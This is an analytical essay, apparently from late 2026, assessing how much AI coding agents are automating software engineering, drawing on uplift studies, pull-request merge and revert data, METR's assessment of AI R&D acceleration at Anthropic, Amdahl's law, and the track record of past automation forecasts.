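In METR's most recent experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked every participant to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. They randomly assigned each person Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, a model four months older, and allowed eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

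This design avoids the problems that ruined METR's second trial. Participants don't have to give up AI, so they have less reason to refuse, and they can't hold back a favourite task. But the result describes only one task, which suits AI unusually well because a computer can easily measure a script's running time. Merali ran an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, where progress is harder to measure, and found that a year of better models cut working time by only about 8%.

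The 1.8 also refers to the hours of human attention needed to reach a particular level of performance, not to the speed of the final script. In optimisation work the early improvements are usually the easy ones, so a person who is hours ahead may end up with only a slightly better script.

Hua's results and METR's seem to conflict, but a speedup on one kind of task can fit with a small rise in total output. The step from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 is about three upgrades long, since Opus 4.7 and 4.8 came between them. Three upgrades at 2.4% each would raise weekly merges by about 7%. A 1.8-fold speedup would produce the same rise if it applied to about 15% of a developer's working time:

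1 / (0.85 + 0.15/1.8) ≈ 1.07.

At Hua's upper limit, three upgrades would add 34%, which corresponds to about 57% of working time. Earlier studies put the share of time developers spend coding at 9% to 61%, and both shares fall within that range. So it is quite possible that Fable 5 nearly doubles the speed of some work while most developers' totals barely change.

### Which of the agents' changes projects accept

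The merge rate is more informative in established projects, where somebody other than the author often decides whether to merge. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Of these, 71% were merged. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed the same pull requests for 90 days after merging and added 4,027 by human developers from some of the same projects. Kraishan counted a change as reverted if a later commit to its most-edited file had a message suggesting that something was being undone.

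| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% |
| Human developers | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% |

The overall merge rate of 71% mostly reflects Codex, which opened almost two thirds of the agents' pull requests. Projects merged only 51% of those from other agents. Part of the difference is probably that Codex users can look at the finished change before opening a pull request, while Copilot opens one when it starts work, so its failed attempts are public too.

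Merge rates also varied by type of task. Projects merged 84% of the agents' changes to documentation and 79% of those to the automatic checks that run on new code, but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make software faster. The agents' best-known benchmark scores come from SWE-bench, which consists mainly of bug fixes, a task they do comparatively badly in real projects. Projects also merged larger changes less often, and each additional failed check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%.

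Agents' pull requests are often rejected for reasons other than bad code. Ehsani and colleagues examined 562 rejected pull requests by hand. No person had engaged with 228 of them before they were closed, and 142 duplicated work in another pull request. Only 133 failed because of the code, usually because it broke the project's build or tests. A better model would avoid many of those 133 failures, but it wouldn't give maintainers more time to read what agents send them.

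All of these pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, when the best models had time horizons of an hour or two. The merge rates are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now. The reasons for rejection may stay relevant for longer, since a shortage of reviewers gets worse as agents produce more pull requests.

### What happens to the code afterwards

By one classic estimate, maintenance accounts for about 70% of what software costs, so a change that passes review can still be expensive later. Kraishan found no general sign of such later costs from agents' changes in the 90 days after a merge. Codex's changes were reverted about half as often as people's, and Devin's were reverted somewhat more often than people's. The other three agents' revert rates didn't differ significantly from people's. A pattern associated with security weaknesses appeared in 2.9% of agents' changes,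 compared with 4.6% of people's.

That last result seems to contradict the open-source logs in which barely supervised agents introduced security weaknesses at nine times the human rate, but the two studies cover different situations. Kraishan looked at changes submitted to popular projects and searched their text for suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the code. That method can't detect flaws in a program's logic, so it may miss subtler mistakes by agents that avoid the obvious patterns.

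Revert rates can vary greatly with the definition of a revert. Kraishan counts 11.5% of human changes as reverted. Hua found a rate of 0.3% within 30 days among the Fable 5 users, counting only later pull requests that named the original one and had "revert" in the title. The projects and time limits differ, but much of the gap must come from the definition, because Kraishan's method counts a change as reverted even when a later commit undoes a different change to the same file.

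Kraishan's figures for later edits show the same sensitivity. The median Claude Code change had 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, and the median human change had 5.3. Most of the agent's apparent tenfold advantage comes from the greater length of its changes. The median Claude Code change was 495 lines long and the median human change was 52, so both work out at between two and three follow-up commits per change.

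*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested how much such choices affect the answer. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether agents' code lasts as long as people's before somebody modifies it. Popescu and colleagues found that human lines outlast those of every agent they studied, while Xia and Miller found similar lifetimes but more bug fixes in the agents' code. Rahman and colleagues analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 defensible ways, varying, for example, whether to follow a line when it moves to another file, whether to count lines or whole pull requests, and whether to compare code only within the same project.

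Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot in these data, tended to last longer than human code. The analysis choices changed the size of that difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, which works with much less supervision, the result depended on those choices. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as an independent observation, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed people modifying Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, only three did, no more than they got after shuffling the labels at random.

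If a project deletes a module with 5,000 lines of Devin's code, an analysis that treats each line as independent would count 5,000 pieces of evidence against Devin. But the project made only one decision, perhaps because it had dropped the feature. A study with hundreds of thousands of lines may contain only a couple of hundred independent observations, one for each project.

Even a perfect measure of survival would be hard to interpret, because code can last when it is good, when nobody uses it, or when nobody understands it well enough to change it. Researchers have tried to address this by classifying the reason for each modification, but classifications based on keywords in commit messages agree poorly with human judgment. The keyword method showed Devin's code changing for different reasons than people's code. That difference disappeared when the reasons were classified by language models,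 which were about as consistent as two people would be.

People made most of the later modifications to the agents' code under every definition and time limit that Rahman and colleagues tried. When an agent did modify such code, it was nearly always the agent that had written it. In these projects, agents had taken over part of the writing, while people still did most of the maintenance. An AI system would also have to do that maintenance before it could run a project.

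## What AI companies and other employers have handed over to AI

If AI is taking over software engineering, the change should appear first at AI companies, whose engineers get new models before anyone else and use them heavily. These companies also publish figures about their own engineering, although they choose which ones to publish.

### How much of the code AI writes

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's code base. The share was only a few per cent before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the company-wide average was nearer 50%, although some teams had already reached 90%.

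Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code, which human developers then review. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* puts the share at 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. The evidence about OpenAI is anecdotal. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher there, who posts under the name Roon, as saying "100%, I don't write code anymore". The same article quotes Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, as saying that he had shipped 49 pull requests in two days with code written entirely by Claude.

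These percentages are hard to compare. Anthropic counts merged code and Google counts new code, and a line that an engineer described in detail may count the same as one the agent wrote without detailed instructions. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's figures are unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that most of Claude's code adds to what engineers were already producing rather than replacing it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of those lines, the other 20% would be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Even if Claude wrote every line, seven eighths of its output would be beyond the 2024 level.

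### The work that people kept

Anthropic sorts tasks by how much the engineer has to decide. A new engineer might repair a broken export button, a more experienced one might find out why the network slows down under load, and the most senior ones decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says that people still have to set the goal but no longer have to specify how to reach it, and that Claude's judgement in choosing goals is still far behind people's.

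By May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time and found the debugging option responsible in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. The cause was unknown at the start, but the goal was clear and easy to check by seeing whether the jobs stopped crashing.

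Anthropic's 76% success rate is far above the 35% to 46% that OpenAI reported for research tasks of a few hours. But another Claude model judged which of Anthropic's sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic's tasks may have been much shorter.

Anthropic also tested Claude on choosing the next step in an investigation. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A second Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5, a model from five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, though with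 129 cases it could easily be a few points larger or smaller.

In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The agents' solution also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

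### Why eight times the code is not eight times the speed

Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. One reason is that writing code is only part of the work. Suppose a new feature takes a team 20 working days. The first column of this table shows how the team spends them. The second shows what happens if AI makes writing and testing the code ten times faster. In the third, AI also makes review, integration (fitting the change into the rest of the system) and experiments ten times faster.

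| Step | Without AI | Faster coding | Faster coding, review, integration and experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to build | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Writing and testing code | 10 days | 1 day | 1 day |
| Review | 2 days | 2 days | 0.2 days |
| Integration | 2 days | 2 days | 0.2 days |
| Experiments with customers | 2 days | 2 days | 0.2 days |
| Approval | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
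| **Total** | **20 days** | **11 days** | **5.6 days** |
| **Speedup** | | **1.8** | **3.6** |

The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who used this reasoning in the 1960s to show the limits of running a program on many processors. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI makes half the work ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. If it makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speedups would be only 2 and 5.

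Each further improvement in coding helps less. Once writing and testing takes one day out of 11, making it ten times faster again saves less than a day. To double the speedup from 1.8 to 3.6, the team has to hand over work that agents do less reliably. Some of that work can't be sped up, because customers take as long as before to react to a new checkout page. Faster coding can also slow the other steps. If the extra code increased the review time from two days to four, the speedup would fall from 1.8 to about 1.5.

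Amdahl's law assumes that the team does the same work as before, but supporters of rapid automation can fairly object that teams change what they do. Engineers can start a second feature while the first waits for approval, or do work that nobody had time for. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of an engineer's time, because the company would probably never have assigned anyone to do them.

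The law also helps in judging employees' estimates of their own speedup. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. A fourfold speedup would require AI to do at least 75% of the work instantly, or to make 83% of it ten times faster.

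Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter reading of the claim: Anthropic would have to be as happy with its current AI as it would be with no AI and staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Greenblatt considered a speedup of that kind very unlikely.

METR had already criticised how Anthropic used an earlier survey. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the work itself.

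### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR later looked for such a speedup itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed outside study of how far AI is speeding up an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. It also reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens but no payment. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

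Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

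METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

This calculation helps reconcile METR's headline with what Anthropic had said in August, when the company did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). METR's "twice as fast" compares Anthropic with its own past. But the August statement also omitted Anthropic's estimate. Brinsa reports that in the private version of its document, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

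The precise figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that AI plausibly caused. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be

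Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Models improve through larger training runs and better methods. METR is confident that faster growth in training runs doesn't explain the acceleration, so methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.

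Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computer time for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to

√(labour × experiments).

With the same amount of computer time, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also tend to find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra therefore estimates a speedup of about ten times for Anthropic's researchers today, but stresses that it could be much more or less.

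In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because staff voted with emoji on the messaging service Slack and METR treated the result as very loose. Cotra's estimate also assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour mattered twice as much, doubling the rate of discovery would take only 2.8 times the labour, and tripling it would take 5.2 times.

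By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup would require AI to take over at least 90% of the researchers' work. AI could do that much and still be unable to work alone. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, though staff saw "signs of life". One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them. In that account, AI does most of the work, but people still choose the experiments.

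### Objections to the assessment

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist makes the best objection to METR's account of the cause. The top scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no speedup then, but had one of about the same size in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's speedup could have come from the same advance in training, a year later.

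METR's result of 1.4 for all developers fits this objection, since a company that is catching up will accelerate more than the field as a whole. METR offers two other explanations for the low figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR already allows for part of the objection, saying that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. But the continued fast pace doesn't prove that AI became the main cause, because OpenAI's faster pace also continued after 2024 without good coding agents. METR's reasons for crediting AI are mostly in the parts that Anthropic redacted. The objection therefore weakens the 80% figure more than the finding that progress is faster.

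One unusually good model may also be distorting the trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could suggest only a jump. That view is hard to maintain because the unreleased models kept improving at the faster rate after the jump. Even dprkay's version includes an acceleration, and 1.63 lies within METR's interval.

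The complaint that outsiders can't check the conclusion is harder to answer. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

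Readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, but they have some protection because METR controlled its own conclusions and could say where redactions mattered. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

The kind of task matters most in judging whether AI will soon automate software engineering. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Models could start improving twice as fast at such tasks without improving twice as fast at deciding what to build.

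### Whether the models could do the research alone

METR also reports on individual models before their release. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but METR's tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

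By September, METR was relying mainly on other evidence. For its report on Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, all supplied by Anthropic. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days.

In November, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because it did so well at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR was uncertain, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. It had reached this view by 23 September, before it finished the longer assessment, in which it had much better access to internal information.

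The two findings are compatible. A model can nearly double the pace of research while people choose the experiments and correct its mistakes, yet be unable to do the research without them. AI research is demanding, so a model that can't do it alone might still automate simpler software work. But the weaknesses METR found, in choosing goals and deciding what information matters, would also cause problems at a company that makes accounting software.

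### Agents at other companies

Most software engineers work for companies that don't build AI models, and agents are spreading quickly there too. Anthropic reports that coding agents now work on more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as they did in late 2025, and that people who use Claude Code average 20 hours a week with it. However, that average only covers people who chose to use it, and a project with agent activity may have received only one small change from an agent.

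Spending has also grown. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Part of that acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, made up an increasing share of the total. The revenue also comes from uses of AI other than engineering, so it is only a rough guide to how much engineering customers hand over.

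As agents write more code, engineers spend more of their time reviewing it. Suppose five engineers each merge one change a day and every change takes half an hour to review. The team then spends two and a half hours a day on review, or about 6% of its time. If agents raise the number of changes eightfold, matching the rise in Anthropic's count of lines of code, review takes 20 hours a day, or half the team's time. Open-source maintainers already leave many pull requests from agents unread, and Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck in its own work if people can't keep up with Claude.

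Anthropic has Claude review every proposed code change before it is merged. When the company tested this reviewer on its past code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. This is a real benefit because very good engineers had missed those bugs. But the other two thirds would still have reached customers, so Claude can't yet replace human reviewers.

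### Why job numbers say little about automation

Employment can be a misleading measure of automation. Anthropic kept hiring while Claude's share of the code rose from a few per cent to more than 80%, so the automation would not be visible from headcount alone. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the faster progress.

The same degree of automation can raise or lower the number of software engineers, depending on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. Suppose AI halves the labour needed for each feature, and the price halves too because engineers' pay is the only cost. If customers then buy twice as many features, the number of engineers stays the same. It rises by about 40% if they buy 2.8 times as many, and falls by about 30% if they buy only 1.4 times as many.

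Demand rises less when engineers' pay is only part of the cost. If pay is half the cost, halving the labour cuts the price by only a quarter. Customers who would have bought 2.8 times as much at half the price might now buy about 1.5 times as much, and employment would fall by 23%. The effect on jobs therefore depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall and on a company's other costs, as well as on what agents can do.

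Employment can also fall for reasons unrelated to what AI has automated. In the survey of executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, far more had cut staff in anticipation of AI than because of AI they were already using. Companies also cut staff when sales fall or borrowing becomes expensive, and executives may prefer to blame AI.

Job numbers are useful when paired with a measure of output. If a company goes from 100 engineers to 60 and its product keeps improving at the same rate, with no increase in outages and no contractors doing the missing work, something has replaced 40 engineers. A company whose product stops improving after the same reduction has shrunk without replacing their work.

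## How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts that machines will take over programming are about as old as programming languages. Enough of their target dates have passed to show which mistakes forecasters tend to make.

### Automatic programming

In the early 1950s, programmers wrote every machine instruction by hand, and "automatic programming" meant any tool that wrote some of them for the programmer. The IBM team that developed Fortran, one of the first widely used programming languages, wrote in 1954 that Fortran "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Three years later, the team described a programmer who wrote a 47-statement Fortran program in four hours after a one-day course. The compiler turned the program into about 1,000 machine instructions, which he thought would have taken him three days to write by hand.

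Fortran therefore did most of what the team had promised for coding, in the sense the word had then, but it didn't eliminate debugging. Even that programmer's first version gave the wrong output, because one of his statements contained a mistake.

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, thought that programmers were more likely to become extinct than powerful, because computers would learn to program themselves. In 1965 he predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Neither prediction had come true by 1985. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost 40.

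In the 1980s the US government was planning a missile defence system that would depend on an enormous program nobody could test under real conditions. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned from an advisory panel on the project in 1985 and explained in a series of essays why nobody could trust such software. In one essay, he called automatic programming a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time, because somebody still had to describe how to solve the problem.

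Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet* that some of the difficulty of software comes from the tools of the day, such as slow compilers. He called this difficulty accidental, and called the rest essential because it comes from the problem itself. For example, a shop's refund rule may take only one line of code in any language, but somebody still has to choose the rule.

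Brooks predicted that no single development would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. By Amdahl's law, a tool could do that only if at least 90% of the work was accidental, meaning not inherent in the software itself, and Brooks thought earlier tools had already removed most of the accidental work.

Brooks's prediction held for its decade, but his argument applies to AI only if AI doesn't do the essential work, and AI now does some of it. Brooks recommended building quick prototypes because customers often can't say what they want until they have tried something. An agent can build three versions of a search page in an afternoon. Parnas's description also fits less well now, since engineers at Anthropic often give an agent a goal without a method. Cotra and Anthropic's staff have estimated tenfold and twelvefold speedups, which would exceed Brooks's limit, although both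 figures are very rough.

Brooks also wrote that the hardest part of building software is deciding precisely what to build. Agents are still weak at this. His distinction is still a good guide to which work AI will take over last, but it is no longer a good reason to expect only modest gains.

### Radiology and self-driving cars

In November 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten, and both periods have now passed.

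By 2025, US regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, yet American hospitals offered a record number of training places for radiologists that year, and radiologists' pay had risen by almost half in a decade. As Second Thoughts notes, radiologists spend more time on other work, such as talking to patients and colleagues, than on analysing images. Most of the products also detect only a few kinds of problem, and a doctor normally remains responsible for the diagnosis. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

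Google's attempt to remove the driver from cars took longer than its co-founder Sergey Brin predicted. In 2005 a car built at Stanford University drove itself 132 miles across a desert, and in 2007 several cars handled traffic on a mock city street. In 2012 Brin said ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, first opened a driverless service to the general public in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix, and opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024.

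The first public service opened 13 years after the mock city, and it took several more years to become large. Driverless cars did eventually arrive, so people who concluded from the missed dates that they never would were also wrong. Waymo now gives hundreds of thousands of rides a week in American cities with nobody at the wheel, although remote staff still advise cars that get stuck.

The delay came largely from rare situations, such as an unusual roadworks layout, that a demonstration never includes but a fleet meets every day. Coding agents also do worse outside test conditions. However, most software mistakes don't injure anyone, companies can often undo them, and a new model can reach every customer on the day of its release. A company can also start with low-risk tasks, while a car on a public road needs to be very safe from its first trip. These differences suggest a shorter delay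 for most software, though perhaps not for software in medical devices.

### Recent forecasts and their results

The table shows how three sets of recent forecasts turned out, along with several by people who expected slower progress. The first set is from Amodei, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The second is from *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI takes over coding in early 2027. The group graded the scenario's first year in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The third is from Cotra, who published her forecasts for 2026 in January of that year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Several of the other results come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Revenue figures are annualised,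 meaning one month's revenue times twelve.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Late: about 50% at Anthropic in October 2025, over 80% by June 2026 |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | Late: true of some engineers, but not of Anthropic or Google as a whole |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | Late: 74.5%, and over 85% only in spring 2026 |
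| *AI 2027*: leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | Late: October 2025 |
| *AI 2027*: leading AI company's revenue at $38 billion | September 2026 | Early: about $65 billion |
| Cotra: 24-hour time horizon | December 2026 | Early: about 40 hours in November |
| Cotra: revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at $110 billion | December 2026 | Probably early: the first two reached $100 billion by July |
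| Cotra: AI probably can't write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theory journal | December 2026 | Wrong by October |
| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems | About 2054 | Early: September 2026 |
| Marcus: no AI system will do more than four of a set of hard tasks | End of 2025 | Right |

Amodei's forecast was wrong by less than many reports suggest. In January 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* said the forecast covered all software code by the end of 2025, which changed both its date and its scope. The Information also took it to mean all code. It asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade the forecast, and the chatbot gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote 20% to 25% of the code that companies put to use. The chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but the forecast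 missed by a wide margin if it meant all code.

Redwood Research judged that Amodei's forecast was wrong even on the more generous reading, in which he meant only Anthropic. It criticised him more for saying in October 2025 that the forecast was "absolutely true" and only then adding that this applied to many teams but not all. It estimated that reaching 90% would take nine to 15 months. Anthropic's figure of "more than 80%" came at 15 months, so even that estimate may have been slightly too early. The change came sooner for some engineers. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported in January that the head of Claude Code had written no code himself for more than two months.

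One miss says little about a forecaster. A common way to score a forecast is by the probability it gave to what actually happened. If Amodei thought there was a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, as Redwood Research assumes, he gave the actual outcome 35%. Someone who had given it 80% would beat him by

log₂(0.80/0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits,

where one bit means having given the outcome twice the probability. A forecaster with a good record could easily lose that much on a single question.

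### A scenario whose grade kept changing

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project found that the measurable predictions in *AI 2027* were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed, and judged that most of the descriptive ones were on schedule. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents in 2025 would make substantial changes on their own but remain unreliable in practice. Descriptions like this are easier to get right than numbers, and the project was assessing its own forecast.

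Whether the 80% time horizon grew faster than the scenario forecast depends on the version of the forecast. It grew at 1.04 times the speed that the scenario's forecasting model implied, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the line on the published graph, which contained an error.

By August, Lifland and colleagues put the overall speed at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. Part of the rise may have come from dropping old questions, such as the one about the missed SWE-bench score. They also counted one clear miss, the prediction that China's government would bring the country's AI projects together in mid-2026. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, they concluded that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast, which was five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Less than three months earlier, a speedup that large had less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive model.

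The 1.7 figure depends on METR's disputed guess about how much of the acceleration AI caused, so the scenario may not be ahead. But such verdicts are unstable. A reader who dismissed *AI 2027* in early 2026 because it was running at two-thirds speed would have had to reconsider by the end of the year.

### Correcting a forecast too far

Cotra lost confidence in her January forecast within weeks. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, half the figure she had expected for December. In March she called her software forecasts much too conservative and wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she now expected a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

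The November result of about 40 hours was 1.7 times her January forecast. She had given a result that high about a one-in-five chance, so the forecast was too low but not badly wrong. Her March forecast of about 100 hours overcorrected. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would take almost five months to grow from 40 hours to 100.

The correction was still reasonable at the time. Agents had just written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Opus 4.6 had also solved 14 of the 19 METR tasks that take people more than eight hours. But the estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon was too uncertain to be a good reason to raise a forecast fourfold.

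### Forecasts that expected too little

Among forecasts that underestimated AI, those about mathematics were the furthest off. A group of AI researchers, all of whom had published at leading conferences, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium problems, which was 28 years too late. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted such results in July 2025, and Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

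Sceptics also underestimated AI's progress in coding. AI Productivity contrasts Amodei's forecast with that of IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who expected AI to write only 20% to 30% of code. That was close to The Information's estimate for the industry in autumn 2025, but Google now reports that AI writes 75% of its new code. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, Todd forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

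Some of these errors came from dislike of the technology. Piper (2025), in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, reviewed predictions for 2025 and found that people who disliked AI tended to assume it must also be incompetent or useless, and so predicted poorly. Other errors came from caution. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress then followed the new trend.

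Forecasts that doubted AI's broad competence have done better. *2025 in AI predictions* judges that Marcus correctly predicted that no AI system would manage more than four of the tasks he had set with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. One of those tasks is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description.

### Whether capability comes early and unsupervised use late

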